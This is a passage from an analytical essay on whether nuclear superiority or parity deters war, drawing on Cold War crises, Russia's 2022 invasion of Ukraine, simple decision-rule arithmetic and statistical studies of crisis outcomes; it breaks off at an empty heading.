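Miles's evidence is stronger on Able Archer, because he uses documents from the side whose beliefs are in dispute. But most KGB files remain closed, and former officials may not want to admit that they were close to panic. His evidence doesn't show that Soviet leaders felt secure. Warsaw Pact officials were very worried about falling behind. A 1995 study, published in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), found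 that American analysts had understated Soviet fears of a first strike.

Andropov described the danger differently to different people. Two months after warning his KGB officers about a first strike, he told the head of East German intelligence that the Americans were not willing to start a war. He thought they wanted military superiority so they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". This is a fear of having to make concessions after falling behind, and the same fear drives the declining state in the bargaining model.

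American intelligence could have prepared for the possibility that the fear was real without concluding that it was. The Board recommended that analysts estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival really fears an attack, that making an exercise less threatening causes a loss of 1, and that ignoring a real fear causes an average loss of 50. The expected loss from ignoring the possible fear is 0.10 × 50 = 5, which is more than 1, so changing the exercise is worthwhile even though the fear is probably not real.

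### Russia's misjudgement in 2022

Russia's leaders greatly overestimated their advantage when they invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The year before, Russia had spent about eleven times as much as Ukraine on its armed forces. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022), in a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found that Russia planned to complete the invasion in ten days and be ready to annex the country by August. They estimated that Russian forces north of Kyiv outnumbered the defenders by about twelve to one. By early April those forces had retreated.

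Russia was right that it had more troops near Kyiv, but wrong about how well they would fight and how strongly Ukrainians would resist. President Putin planned the invasion with a small group of advisers, and many Russian units learned of it only shortly before it began, so few people could challenge his assumptions. The nearly bloodless seizure of Crimea in 2014 may also have made another quick victory seem likely.

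American officials made a similar mistake, though they had no reason to flatter Putin. They correctly predicted the invasion but thought Kyiv might fall within days. Flattery and secrecy therefore cannot fully explain the error. Fighting quality and morale are hard for anyone to judge before a war.

In terms of the decision rule, Russia overestimated its chance of winning and underestimated its losses. If victory is worth 100 and peace 40, a leader who expects a 0.9 chance of winning and losses of 10 values an attack at 80. With a 0.4 chance and losses of 60, the attack is worth −20. Putin had other motives, including Ukraine's growing ties with NATO, but he would have had much less reason to invade if he had expected a long war with heavy losses.

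### Why the direction of the error matters

Suppose two equal rivals each have a 0.5 chance of winning a war. Each values victory at 100 and peace at 40, and would lose 30 by fighting. An attack is worth 20, less than peace, so neither attacks. If one state wrongly puts its chance at 0.8, an attack seems worth 50, more than peace, so it goes to war. If it wrongly puts its chance at 0.2, an attack seems worth −10. It stays at peace but has a strong reason to arm, as the United States did when it believed in the missile gap.

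A state can still be led to attack by underestimating its future position. Suppose the same state knows that its chance of winning is 0.5 today but wrongly expects it to fall to 0.2 within a few years. If that expectation reduces the value it places on peace to 10, a preventive attack worth 20 will seem the better choice. Germany's fear in 1914 of a stronger Russia could have had the same effect even if it was exaggerated.

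A defender therefore needs to know which mistake its rival is making. Ukraine might have deterred Russia in 2022 by convincing Putin that its army would fight well and that a quick victory was impossible. But Soviet leaders in 1983 already believed they were falling behind, so a larger display of American strength would probably have made them more afraid.

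## How did the United States and the Soviet Union behave as the nuclear gap opened and closed?

In 1945 the United States had the only nuclear weapons in the world, and by the late 1970s it had slightly fewer than the Soviet Union. The two countries remained rivals throughout, so the Cold War shows how they behaved as a very wide gap in nuclear power closed. If American superiority restrained Soviet leaders, they should have taken more risks as they caught up, but if parity restrains both sides, dangerous confrontations should have become rarer.

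| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American warheads per Soviet warhead | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 170 | None |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 3,322 | 7.7 | 497 |
| 1969 | 27,552 | 10,538 | 2.6 | 2,036 |
| 1979 | 24,138 | 27,935 | 0.9 | 6,700 |

Most of the American figures come from the US Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), and the 1949 figure comes from an older department fact sheet. The Soviet totals are outside estimates, which CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* reproduces. The last column comes from Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997), which estimates the warheads on long-range bombers, intercontinental missiles and missile submarines, the weapons that could reach American cities.

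Whether the United States or the Soviet Union was ahead in 1979 depends on which nuclear warheads one counts. The Soviet Union had more in total, but the Pentagon counted 9,200 American strategic warheads and 5,000 Soviet ones that January.

### Berlin and Korea under American superiority

In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors of Berlin, even though only the United States had nuclear weapons. The American monopoly may have limited how far Stalin went. When the Western powers supplied the city by air, Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but did not shoot them down, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. American leaders were cautious too. Soviet troops far outnumbered Western ones in the area, and when General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, wanted to send an armed convoy to the city, Washington refused.

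In July 1948 President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, and American officials later believed it had worked. None of those planes could carry an atomic bomb. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs that year, and a team of technicians needed about two days to assemble each one. Norris and Cochran count four B-36s and 18 B-50s equipped for atomic weapons that December, along with some older B-29s.

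American planners also doubted that their bombs would win a war. In May 1949 a committee of officers reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The officers expected the attacks to kill up to 2.7 million people, about a tenth of the Soviet death toll in the Second World War. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe.

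In April 1950 *NSC 68*, a secret report on American strategy for President Truman, warned that Soviet leaders might try "piecemeal aggression against others", counting on the United States not to start an atomic war unless they attacked it directly. Two months later North Korea invaded South Korea with Stalin's approval.

In 1949, Stalin rejected the North Korean leader Kim Il-sung's plans to invade the South. According to Soviet records of their talks in spring 1950, he changed his mind partly because the Communists had won in China and partly because he thought the Americans were now less likely to intervene. One reason he gave for thinking so was that the Soviet Union had its own bomb. The United States had 299 warheads by then and the Soviet Union about five, so even a tiny arsenal may have made Stalin more confident.

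But Stalin avoided an open war with the United States. He told Kim Il Sung to ask China if he needed more troops, and when Soviet pilots later joined the fighting, they flew aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. American nuclear superiority did not prevent the invasion of South Korea, but it may have helped keep the Soviet Union from fighting openly.

In October 1950 Stalin urged Mao to send Chinese troops to Korea. He argued that if war with the United States was inevitable, it would be better to fight now than in a few years, when Japan would have rearmed as an American ally. This was an argument for preventive attack, made by the weaker side. But Stalin was trying to persuade an ally to do the fighting, so the argument may overstate his own willingness to risk a war.

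The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea. It wanted to keep its limited stockpile for a war in Europe, the idea alarmed its allies, and North Korea had few suitable targets. President Eisenhower later claimed that his nuclear threats brought about the armistice of July 1953. His claim is hard to establish because Stalin had died in March and his successors already wanted to end the war.

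### Why the United States rejected preventive war

Some people in the West thought the United States should attack before the Soviet Union built a large arsenal. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the Pentagon, names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who made this argument. In August 1950 the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. The historian Gentile notes that American leaders often hinted at preventive war without openly recommending it, because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

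Support for preventive war was strongest in the Air Force. According to the thesis *Winged Defiance*, an influential group of its leaders drafted plans for such a war, pressed the idea on civilian officials and taught it to officers at the Air War College. In a 1950 newspaper interview, the college's commandant, General Orvil Anderson, argued for an attack on the Soviet Union, and the Air Force suspended him.

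American officials had reason to worry about the future. NSC 68 estimated that by 1954 the Soviet Union could seriously damage vital centres of the United States in a surprise attack. It also suggested that two large arsenals might act "not as a deterrent, but as an incitement to war", because each side would have so much to gain from striking first. Paul Nitze, the State Department official who led the drafting, thought the prospect of war had become "considerably greater" since the previous autumn, according to his biography, *America's Cold Warrior*.

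Even so, NSC 68 rejected a preventive attack. It predicted that an atomic blow would not make the Soviet government surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. The war might ruin Western Europe, which it was meant to protect. Many Americans and Europeans would also consider a surprise attack wrong, making a stable peace difficult to build afterwards. The report did accept pre-emption, calling for American forces to strike first, if they could, when a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to begin.

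Doubts about the value of victory were so important because they raised the attack threshold. In the earlier example, a state that valued victory at 100, peace at 40 and its losses at 30 would attack if its chance of winning exceeded 0.70. If the destruction of Western Europe cut the value of victory to 60, the threshold would rise to (40 + 30) / 60, or about 1.17, and the state would not attack even if it were certain to win.

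The weakness of the early arsenal cannot be the whole explanation, because American leaders considered the idea again when they had far more powerful weapons. Between 1950 and 1954 the stockpile grew from 299 warheads to 1,703, and its total explosive power rose from about 10 million tons of TNT to 339 million as the first hydrogen bombs arrived. The Soviet Union had only about 150 warheads in 1954, but it was acquiring aircraft that could carry them to the United States.

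In September 1953 Eisenhower wondered in a memo to his secretary of state whether the cost of an endless arms race might one day oblige the United States to start a war at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs proposed that the United States consider deliberately provoking a war with the Soviet Union. That June Eisenhower asked officers what they would do with a victory that left everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins. He decided against provoking a war, and late that year his administration's basic security policy explicitly rejected preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

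*Historical Trends on Preemption* considers moral aversion to starting a war probably the most important reason the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly. NSC 68 partly supports this, because it treats the moral and political objections as enough to rule out an attack. But moral objections are easier to uphold when a war also looks disadvantageous, and American leaders could never expect a quick victory with few losses. Overwhelming nuclear superiority did not lead them to attack, though the record doesn't show which of their reasons was decisive.

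### Berlin from 1958 to 1961

By the late 1950s the Soviet Union could hit the United States with some nuclear weapons, but it was still far behind. Khrushchev nevertheless renewed his lapsed 1958 ultimatum when he met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, again demanding that Western troops leave Berlin. In August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, which stopped its citizens from escaping but left Western troops in place.

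Kennedy's government considered using its nuclear advantage. In September 1961 officials studied a surprise attack with a few bombers to destroy the Soviet long-range force on the ground. They thought it might work but could not rule out millions of American deaths. General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers and land-based missiles, told Kennedy that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first. He also feared that American intelligence had missed some Soviet missiles. Uncertainty about whether a few Soviet weapons would survive made a first strike much less attractive.

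American nuclear superiority may have led Khrushchev to withdraw his latest deadline on 17 October, because he already knew how few long-range missiles he had. Gilpatric's speech about that superiority cannot have caused the retreat, since it came four days later. When American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin later that month, Kennedy and Khrushchev arranged a withdrawal through a private channel.

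### What restrained each side over Cuba?

American superiority also gave Khrushchev a reason to put missiles in Cuba. He wanted to narrow the nuclear gap as well as protect the island from an American invasion. The Soviet Union had 38 intercontinental missile launchers at home in mid-1962 and planned to install 40 launchers for shorter-range missiles in Cuba. That would have roughly doubled the land-based missile launchers it could use against the United States.

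The case that superiority forced Khrushchev to retreat rests on how much more the Soviet Union stood to lose in a nuclear war. The United States had nearly eight times as many warheads. Of the Soviet Union's 497 strategic warheads, about 390 were for bombers, and Norris and Cochran note that the Soviet Union did not keep its bombers on alert. On 24 October the American strategic forces moved to their highest level of readiness short of war, and their commander sent the order unencoded, so Soviet intelligence could hear it. The next day Khrushchev told his colleagues to be ready to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba. He announced the withdrawal on 28 October.

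Records of Soviet leadership meetings give this argument some support, because they show that Khrushchev feared war. On 22 October he said he had wanted to intimidate the Americans, not start a war, and that an American attack on Cuba could lead to a much larger conflict. But he doesn't seem to have based his decision on a comparison of warhead totals, and he could have been just as afraid if the arsenals had been equal.

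Kennedy also feared war, despite the American nuclear lead. On the first day of the crisis he remarked that the Soviet Union already had enough weapons to blow up the United States anyway. If an American first strike had destroyed 95% of the 497 Soviet strategic warheads, about 25 would have survived. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead of the air strikes his military advisers wanted, and he secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. He would have had less reason to make that concession if American superiority had made him confident of getting his way.

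Six of Kennedy's former officials, including McNamara, wrote in 1982 that nuclear superiority had not been critical because a nuclear war would have been catastrophic for both sides. They gave more credit to American conventional forces around Cuba. They were writing 20 years after the crisis, during another debate about whether the United States needed more nuclear weapons, which may have influenced their account. The recordings from 1962 are better evidence, and they also show that Kennedy was deeply worried about retaliation. Some of his generals were more confident. General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force, urged an immediate attack and predicted that the Soviet Union would not retaliate if Kennedy stood firm on Berlin.

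Conventional superiority is a good explanation for why the blockade worked. The United States could stop Soviet ships near Cuba and was preparing a large invasion, while Khrushchev could not realistically send reinforcements. But this advantage was less secure than Washington believed. About 42,000 Soviet troops were on the island, roughly four times the American estimate, and they had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about.

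Comparing Cuba with Berlin helps to separate the two explanations. The United States led in nuclear weapons in both crises, but it had the stronger conventional forces only around Cuba. If local forces had determined the outcome, Khrushchev should have been able to push the Western powers out of Berlin. He did not, which suggests that something else restrained him. American nuclear superiority may have done so, but fear of nuclear war would have had the same effect at parity. In both places, the United States was also defending or restoring an arrangement it had already been willing to fight for.

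The crisis made Soviet leaders speak more openly about nuclear danger. *Arms Control*, an encyclopedia article on Soviet policy, quotes a message they sent to the Chinese Communists in 1963: "The atomic bomb does not respect the class principle." They also kept building weapons, and the number of Soviet strategic warheads increased fourfold between 1962 and 1969.

### Did parity make the Soviet Union bolder?

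In 1972 the two governments agreed to limit their defences against missiles and froze the number of their missile launchers for five years. The agreements accepted a rough balance, but they did not stop the competition. They did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries were learning to put several on one missile. The United States had introduced a land-based missile with up to three warheads in 1970 and a submarine missile with up to ten in 1971. The number of Soviet strategic warheads more than tripled between 1969 and 1979.

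Parity did not end nuclear crises either. In October 1973, near the end of the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev warned President Nixon that the Soviet Union might act alone to enforce a ceasefire. Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and American officials feared that Moscow would send them to Egypt. On the night of 24 October, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces.

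Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the leadership's discussions, later wrote that the alert puzzled Soviet leaders, who had no plan to fight the United States in Egypt. They decided not to respond with their own alert. Meanwhile, Washington pressed Israel to let supplies reach the Egyptian army that Israeli forces had surrounded. Both governments wanted to protect an ally without being drawn into a war, and neither needed nuclear superiority to do that. If the alert did discourage Soviet intervention, it did so after the United States had lost its large nuclear lead.

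At a press conference in 1974, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state, asked what strategic superiority meant when both sides had so many weapons, and what anyone could do with it. He later regretted the remark. American critics of arms control thought the Soviet Union had found a use for strategic superiority. It supported Cuban troops with weapons and transport in Angola from 1975 and in Ethiopia from 1977, and it invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

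The timing fits the idea that parity made Soviet leaders bolder, but there are other good explanations. The Soviet Union had acquired more ships and transport aircraft, so it could intervene in places that had been hard to reach. Portugal's withdrawal from Angola created an opening, and Congress blocked covert American aid there because it did not want another Vietnam. In Afghanistan, Soviet leaders were trying to save a failing communist government next door.

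Soviet leaders had also used force when they were far behind. They crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, when the United States had almost nine times as many warheads, and invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. The United States had no intention of fighting over either country. The interventions of the 1970s are therefore better evidence that the Soviet Union expected no American military response in those places than that it had become more willing to risk nuclear war.

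### The window of vulnerability

As Soviet missiles became more accurate and carried more warheads, some Americans began to fear a counterforce strike, an attack aimed at destroying a rival's nuclear forces before it can use them. Paul Nitze, one of the most prominent of them, argued that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy America's land-based missiles with only part of its own force. The president would still have submarines and bombers, but many of their weapons were better suited to destroying cities than to destroying Soviet missile silos. If he used them, the Soviet Union could destroy American cities with the weapons it had kept back. He might therefore surrender, or give way in a crisis before any attack.

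The arithmetic made this sound plausible. The Soviet Union eventually deployed 308 of its largest missiles, the SS-18, and the later versions could carry up to ten warheads each, or 3,080 in total. Aiming two warheads at each of the 1,054 American land-based intercontinental missiles would take 2,108, about two-thirds of that total.

But this calculation leaves out most of the American weapons that were ready to launch. Norris and Cochran's figures imply that the United States had about 5,100 strategic weapons on alert in 1981. In the years before 1991, about 33% of such weapons were on submarines and 36% on bombers. If the shares were similar in 1981, destroying every land-based missile would have left about 3,500 weapons on alert. Even if the bombers had failed to take off in time, the submarines would have had about 1,700. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would have risked his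 country's destruction if the American president chose to use them.

Podvig (2008) argues in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the supposed opening never existed. In 1983, a commission appointed by President Reagan found that the Soviet Union could not easily destroy American bombers and land-based missiles at the same time, because an attack on one would give warning of an attack on the other. In 1985, American analysts concluded that they had overestimated the accuracy of the SS-19, another missile that had contributed to the fear.

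Podvig describes the American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as largely a reaction to Soviet modernisation. As with the missile gap, the United States armed because it mistakenly believed it was falling behind, and its new weapons then alarmed the Soviet Union.

### Soviet doubts about parity

Numerical equality did not make Soviet leaders feel safe. In *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), Brendan Green and Austin Long argued that many of them doubted they had a secure second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Green and Long pointed to Soviet worries about American missile accuracy, submarine tracking and attacks on command centres, and to Soviet spending on mobile missiles, stronger silos and systems for launching quickly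 on warning of an attack.

The way the two countries deployed their forces helps explain these doubts. According to Norris and Cochran, the United States had 60–65% of its missile submarines at sea at any time, compared with only 15–20% for the Soviet Union. Another 15–20% of Soviet missile submarines could launch from port, where they were much easier to destroy. Soviet bombers were not on alert. In a surprise attack, the Soviet Union would have had to rely mainly on land-based missiles whose locations the Americans knew. Even with equal arsenals, the two countries could therefore have had very different numbers of weapons left after a first strike.

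Soviet leaders were also pessimistic about striking first. Burr and Savranskaya report that a Soviet Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, officers told Brezhnev that an American attack would kill about 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when he had to press a button to launch a practice missile, and asked his defence minister to reassure him that it was only an exercise.

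At the time, outsiders had little reliable evidence of Soviet thinking. In 1980 The Christian Science Monitor's *Deterring Nuclear War 2; The Soviet View* reported that Western hawks and doves could each find plenty of quotations and statistics to support their opposing accounts of it. The later interviews are more useful, but former officers had reasons to describe their side as defensive, and some were recalling events from more than 20 years before.

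Arms spending gives a partial check on what leaders said. Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, argues that the superpowers kept competing from 1969 to 1979, when large, secure arsenals should have made further competition pointless, because leaders did not think mutual vulnerability was permanent and believed that better technology could still give one side an advantage. This fits the Soviet doubts that he and Long describe, as well as American behaviour, which Njolstad (1994) summarises in *In Search of Superiority* as a continuous search for superiority.

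However, governments can keep buying weapons even if their leaders are not especially afraid. In the *Book Review Roundtable The Revolution that Failed*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that Green should give more weight to military organisations and bureaucracies, and another reviewer, Sarkar, points to the defence industry. These objections make spending weaker evidence of fear, but they don't account for the 1968 study or Brezhnev's reaction to the exercise.

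If Green and Long are right, the Soviet Union never had the secure parity that its warhead totals suggested. Its behaviour in the 1970s would then be better evidence of how a state acts when it has caught up in numbers but still fears that its rival has better technology, and a poor test of how secure parity affects a state. The Soviet Union responded by building more weapons and preparing to launch them faster, rather than attacking before the gap could widen again.

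### Superiority, parity or no wish for war?

American superiority probably made Soviet leaders more careful once a crisis had begun. It may be one reason Stalin hid his pilots' role in Korea and Khrushchev retreated over Berlin and Cuba. But it did not stop them from starting these confrontations, and the size of the American lead helped cause the Cuban crisis. The Soviet Union made its most dangerous direct challenges while it was behind, so a wide gap does not seem to have made it cautious about starting them.

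No crisis in the 1970s was as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, which is consistent with parity restraining both sides. But the main dispute in Europe had also become less dangerous. The Berlin Wall had stopped the flight of East Germans, and in 1971 the four powers that occupied Berlin agreed on access to the city. With less to fight over, the two sides might have had fewer crises whatever the nuclear balance.

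The best explanation for the absence of a general war is that neither side wanted one enough to accept the likely losses. No Soviet document made public so far shows the leadership deciding to conquer Western Europe and then giving up because of American bombs, though much of the Soviet archive remains closed. Nuclear weapons still mattered, because they were one of the reasons war looked so unattractive. Especially after 1962, it is almost impossible to tell whether a leader had no wish for war or was deterred by the prospect of nuclear retaliation.

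That problem is smaller for the United States before 1950, because the Soviet Union could not yet retaliate against American cities with nuclear weapons. American leaders had a nuclear monopoly, expected to lose it and regarded the Soviet Union as a serious threat, but they did not attack. However, they were broadly satisfied with their country's position in the world, and a war would have exposed their European allies to invasion. A government that wanted to overturn the existing order and expected an easier victory might have attacked while it had the same monopoly.

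## Is there a level of nuclear retaliation above which the gap stops mattering?

In October 1962 the United States had nearly eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, yet Kennedy still feared the few Soviet warheads that might survive an American first strike. According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, he was right to ignore the ratio, because once a state can be sure of inflicting unacceptable damage in retaliation, its rival gains nothing from a larger arsenal. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* quotes Robert Jervis, one of the theory's main proponents, as saying that the ability to destroy a rival's cities is "an absolute, not a relative" capability. If Jervis is right, a state that can destroy ten of its rival's cities is equally safe whether the rival has 500 warheads or 5,000.

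### How much damage is enough?

In the 1960s Robert McNamara's Pentagon defined the necessary level of retaliation as "assured destruction", the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a Soviet surprise attack. Officials took this to mean killing 20–25% of the Soviet population and destroying 50% of Soviet industry. The table gives their damage estimates, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the subject.

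| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

A hundred warheads would meet the standard for industry, but meeting both standards would take about 200. The second hundred would kill only another 6% of the population, and further warheads would add even less for the money.

Two former Pentagon officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, later called the standard a "judgment" that McNamara reached and the president and Congress accepted. Such a judgment is not evidence of how much Soviet leaders were prepared to lose. The diminishing returns did give McNamara a reason to stop adding missiles. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on forces for 1968 to 1972 recommended keeping 1,000 Minuteman missiles but putting several warheads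 on some of them, so the number of warheads could keep growing.

Others think a handful of warheads is enough. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that political leaders would regard the loss of even one city to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. The Diplomat's *Why the Nuclear Revolution Matters* (2024) argues that new nuclear states need only a small, credible force to protect their vital interests.

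The decision rule can produce either answer. Suppose an attacker is certain to win, values victory at 100 and peace at 40, and would lose 30 in the conventional fighting. Before any retaliation, attacking is worth 70, which is 30 more than peace. If the attacker's leader counts each warhead that hits as a loss of 10, three are enough to remove that advantage. If the leader counts each one as a loss of only 0.15, it takes 200. The number also depends on how much the leader values peace. If that value falls from 40 to 10, and each warhead again counts as a loss of 10, it takes six warheads instead of three. There may therefore be a level of retaliation that deters a particular leader in a particular dispute, but no single level deters every leader in every dispute.

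### Working out how many weapons would arrive

A state's total arsenal doesn't show how many weapons it could use after an attack. A simple estimate of the retaliation an attacker should expect is

R = N × (1 − d × k) × r

- N is the number of weapons the defender has
- d is the chance that the attacker locates each one
- k is the chance that the attacker destroys a weapon it has located
- r is the chance that a surviving weapon reaches its target

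Suppose two states each face a rival with 2,000 weapons. State A hides most of its weapons on submarines and mobile launchers, while State B keeps all its weapons in silos the rival can see.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (N) | 100 | 400 |
| Chance of being located (d) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chance of destruction once located (k) | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Chance of reaching the target (r) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
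| Rival's numerical advantage | 20 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| **Expected retaliation (R)** | **68** | **18** |

The rival has a larger numerical advantage over A than over B, but it should expect almost four times as much retaliation from A. If 50 arriving warheads are enough to deter it, it would be deterred from attacking A but not B.

Suppose the rival buys another 2,000 weapons. This doubles both ratios but reduces R only if the new weapons let the rival destroy more of its targets. Aiming more warheads at each located weapon could raise k to 1. B would then have nothing left, while A could still expect 100 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 warheads to arrive. A larger arsenal therefore helps mainly against weapons the attacker can find.

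### Why the average can mislead

The formula gives an average, which can hide a large chance that nothing survives. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol. Suppose it carries 40 warheads, all of which would reach their targets if the submarine survives, and an attacker has a 10% chance of sinking it first. If the attacker also destroys everything in port, R is 40 × 0.9 = 36, but the actual result would be a 90% chance that all 40 warheads arrive and a 10% chance that none do.

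The problem is worse when one failure can disable a whole force. Suppose a state has 100 weapons and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, ten weapons survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 38,000. Now suppose the attacker instead has a 90% chance of disabling the state's command system. If the attack works, no weapon can be launched, and if it fails, all 100 can. The average number of weapons that can be launched is still ten, but the chance of no retaliation is now 90%.

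If victory is worth 100, peace is worth 40 and retaliation would do the attacker 500 in damage, an attack in the independent case is worth about −400. In the command-system case it is worth 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 50, so the attacker prefers it to peace. If the damage would be 1,000, that attack is worth 0 and the attacker prefers peace. A small chance of retaliation can therefore deter an attack, but only if the damage would be enormous. The attacker also has to trust its estimate that the method has a 90% chance of preventing retaliation, although it cannot test the method on the real command system without warning the defender.

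### Do states with more warheads win crises?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that the ratio of arsenals matters even between states that can both retaliate, contrary to nuclear revolution theory. He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in which both sides run a growing risk of nuclear war until one gives in. In his view, the side with more weapons can tolerate a greater risk because it would suffer less in a nuclear war.

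To see how this could work, let V be the value of winning the dispute and L the loss from nuclear war. If giving in is worth zero, a state does better by standing firm as long as the chance of nuclear war is below

V / (V + L)

If the dispute is worth 10 to each side (V = 10), and the harm from nuclear war would be 500 for the stronger side and 1,000 for the weaker side, the highest risk of nuclear war they will accept is about 2% and 1%, respectively. The stronger side can hold out longer, even though both would suffer terribly in a nuclear war. But if the dispute is worth 20 to the weaker side, its limit is also about 2%, and the stronger side loses its advantage.

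Kroenig tested his theory on 26 pairs of opponents in 20 crises between 1946 and 2001. He found that the state with more warheads was more likely to win, even after controlling for conventional power, the stakes and second-strike capability. Charles Glaser, who opened an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, was not convinced that superiority helps when both sides can destroy each other. A leader who expects to lose 50 cities may take little comfort in the enemy losing 100.

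The statistical result is also fragile. *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013), a draft critique, found that a data error had grouped the 26 pairs into 17 clusters. Correcting this and adjusting for the small sample raised the p-value from 0.003 to 0.07, above the usual 0.05 cutoff. The critique also disputed several entries, such as the inclusion of France in the 1961 Berlin crisis with an arsenal listed as zero. If each proposed correction had even a 5% chance of being right, the result would not be significant at the looser 10% level.

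The side with more warheads almost always had stronger conventional forces too. The only exceptions were two observations, from the Angolan and Afghan wars. The data therefore can't show which advantage helped, and more careful coding would not fix that. Higgins and colleagues found that second-strike capability was more consistently associated with winning than superiority was. This fits the idea that R matters more than the ratio, though they warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

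*When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (Sukin, 2023) describes a study by Sukin and Abby Fanlo that tested many definitions of superiority on crises up to 2010. When one extra warhead counted as superiority, the superior side did better. When superiority required at least twice as many warheads, the advantage disappeared. In crises where one side had at least 18 times as many warheads, the weaker side deterred its adversary 82% of the time. Where one side had at least 50 times as many, the stronger side always failed.

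Sukin thinks weaker states can show more resolve because their survival may be at stake. This is plausible and matches the example in which the weaker side's higher stakes cancel out its rival's advantage. But the study has few crises at the highest warhead ratios, and a state that confronts a rival with 18 times as many warheads probably has an unusually strong reason to do so. The study is good evidence that a huge lead doesn't guarantee victory, but much weaker evidence that building more warheads would make a state lose.

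### Do nuclear threats work?

A state might also want nuclear weapons to make demands. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined threats meant to make a rival change its behaviour and concluded that nuclear weapons are "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, an Arms Control Association review of their later book, reports that across 210 threats, nuclear states got what they demanded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. Nuclear states did no better when their target had no nuclear weapons.

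Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat works best if the challenger could seize what it is demanding or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. A nuclear weapon is a poor way to capture territory intact, and using one would do huge political damage to the state that used it. The lower success rate could also be because nuclear states make more ambitious demands. However, Sechser and Fuhrmann reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that their results held when they controlled for other differences between the cases.

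Kroenig replied on the same blog that the two studies measure different causes and outcomes. His study compares the arsenals of two nuclear states in a crisis, while the other study covers threats by states with and without nuclear weapons. A state can also win a crisis without making the other side change its behaviour. The data that Kroenig and Sukin used count the Suez crisis of 1956 as a win for the United States because it staved off a threatened Soviet intervention. That was a success for deterrence, so it provides little evidence about whether nuclear weapons help a state take something from a rival.

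The measure of superiority may also be wrong. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* criticises this research for assuming that warhead counts measure nuclear capability and that governments know the true balance. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that crises work in different ways, so it is unsurprising that results change with which cases researchers choose and how they code them.

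### The crises that never start

The biggest difficulty may be selection, which also limits what the cases of weaker states attacking stronger ones can show. Suppose a stronger state has 100 disputes with weaker ones. In 70 of them, the weaker state gives way before a crisis begins. The other 30 become crises, and the stronger state wins ten. It wins a third of the crises but gets its way in 80% of the disputes. A study of crises alone would miss most of the effect of its superiority.

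Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that researchers on both sides of the debate have neglected whether states had a chance to back out early. When they do, the states that remain tend to be well matched in capability and commitment, so differences in their arsenals should not predict who wins. Arsenals should matter more when a nuclear threat takes the target by surprise, because the target had no chance to back out beforehand.

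One way to reduce the problem is to ask whether nuclear superiority prevents crises from starting. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (Suh, 2023) uses new data on strategic forces and finds that a superior arsenal did not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start a crisis. The result held with several measures of the balance. This is the most relevant statistical evidence on whether a nuclear gap deters, because it includes periods without a crisis. It does not show that nuclear weapons themselves fail to deter, since both states in each pair studied have them.

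### Do nuclear weapons prevent war?

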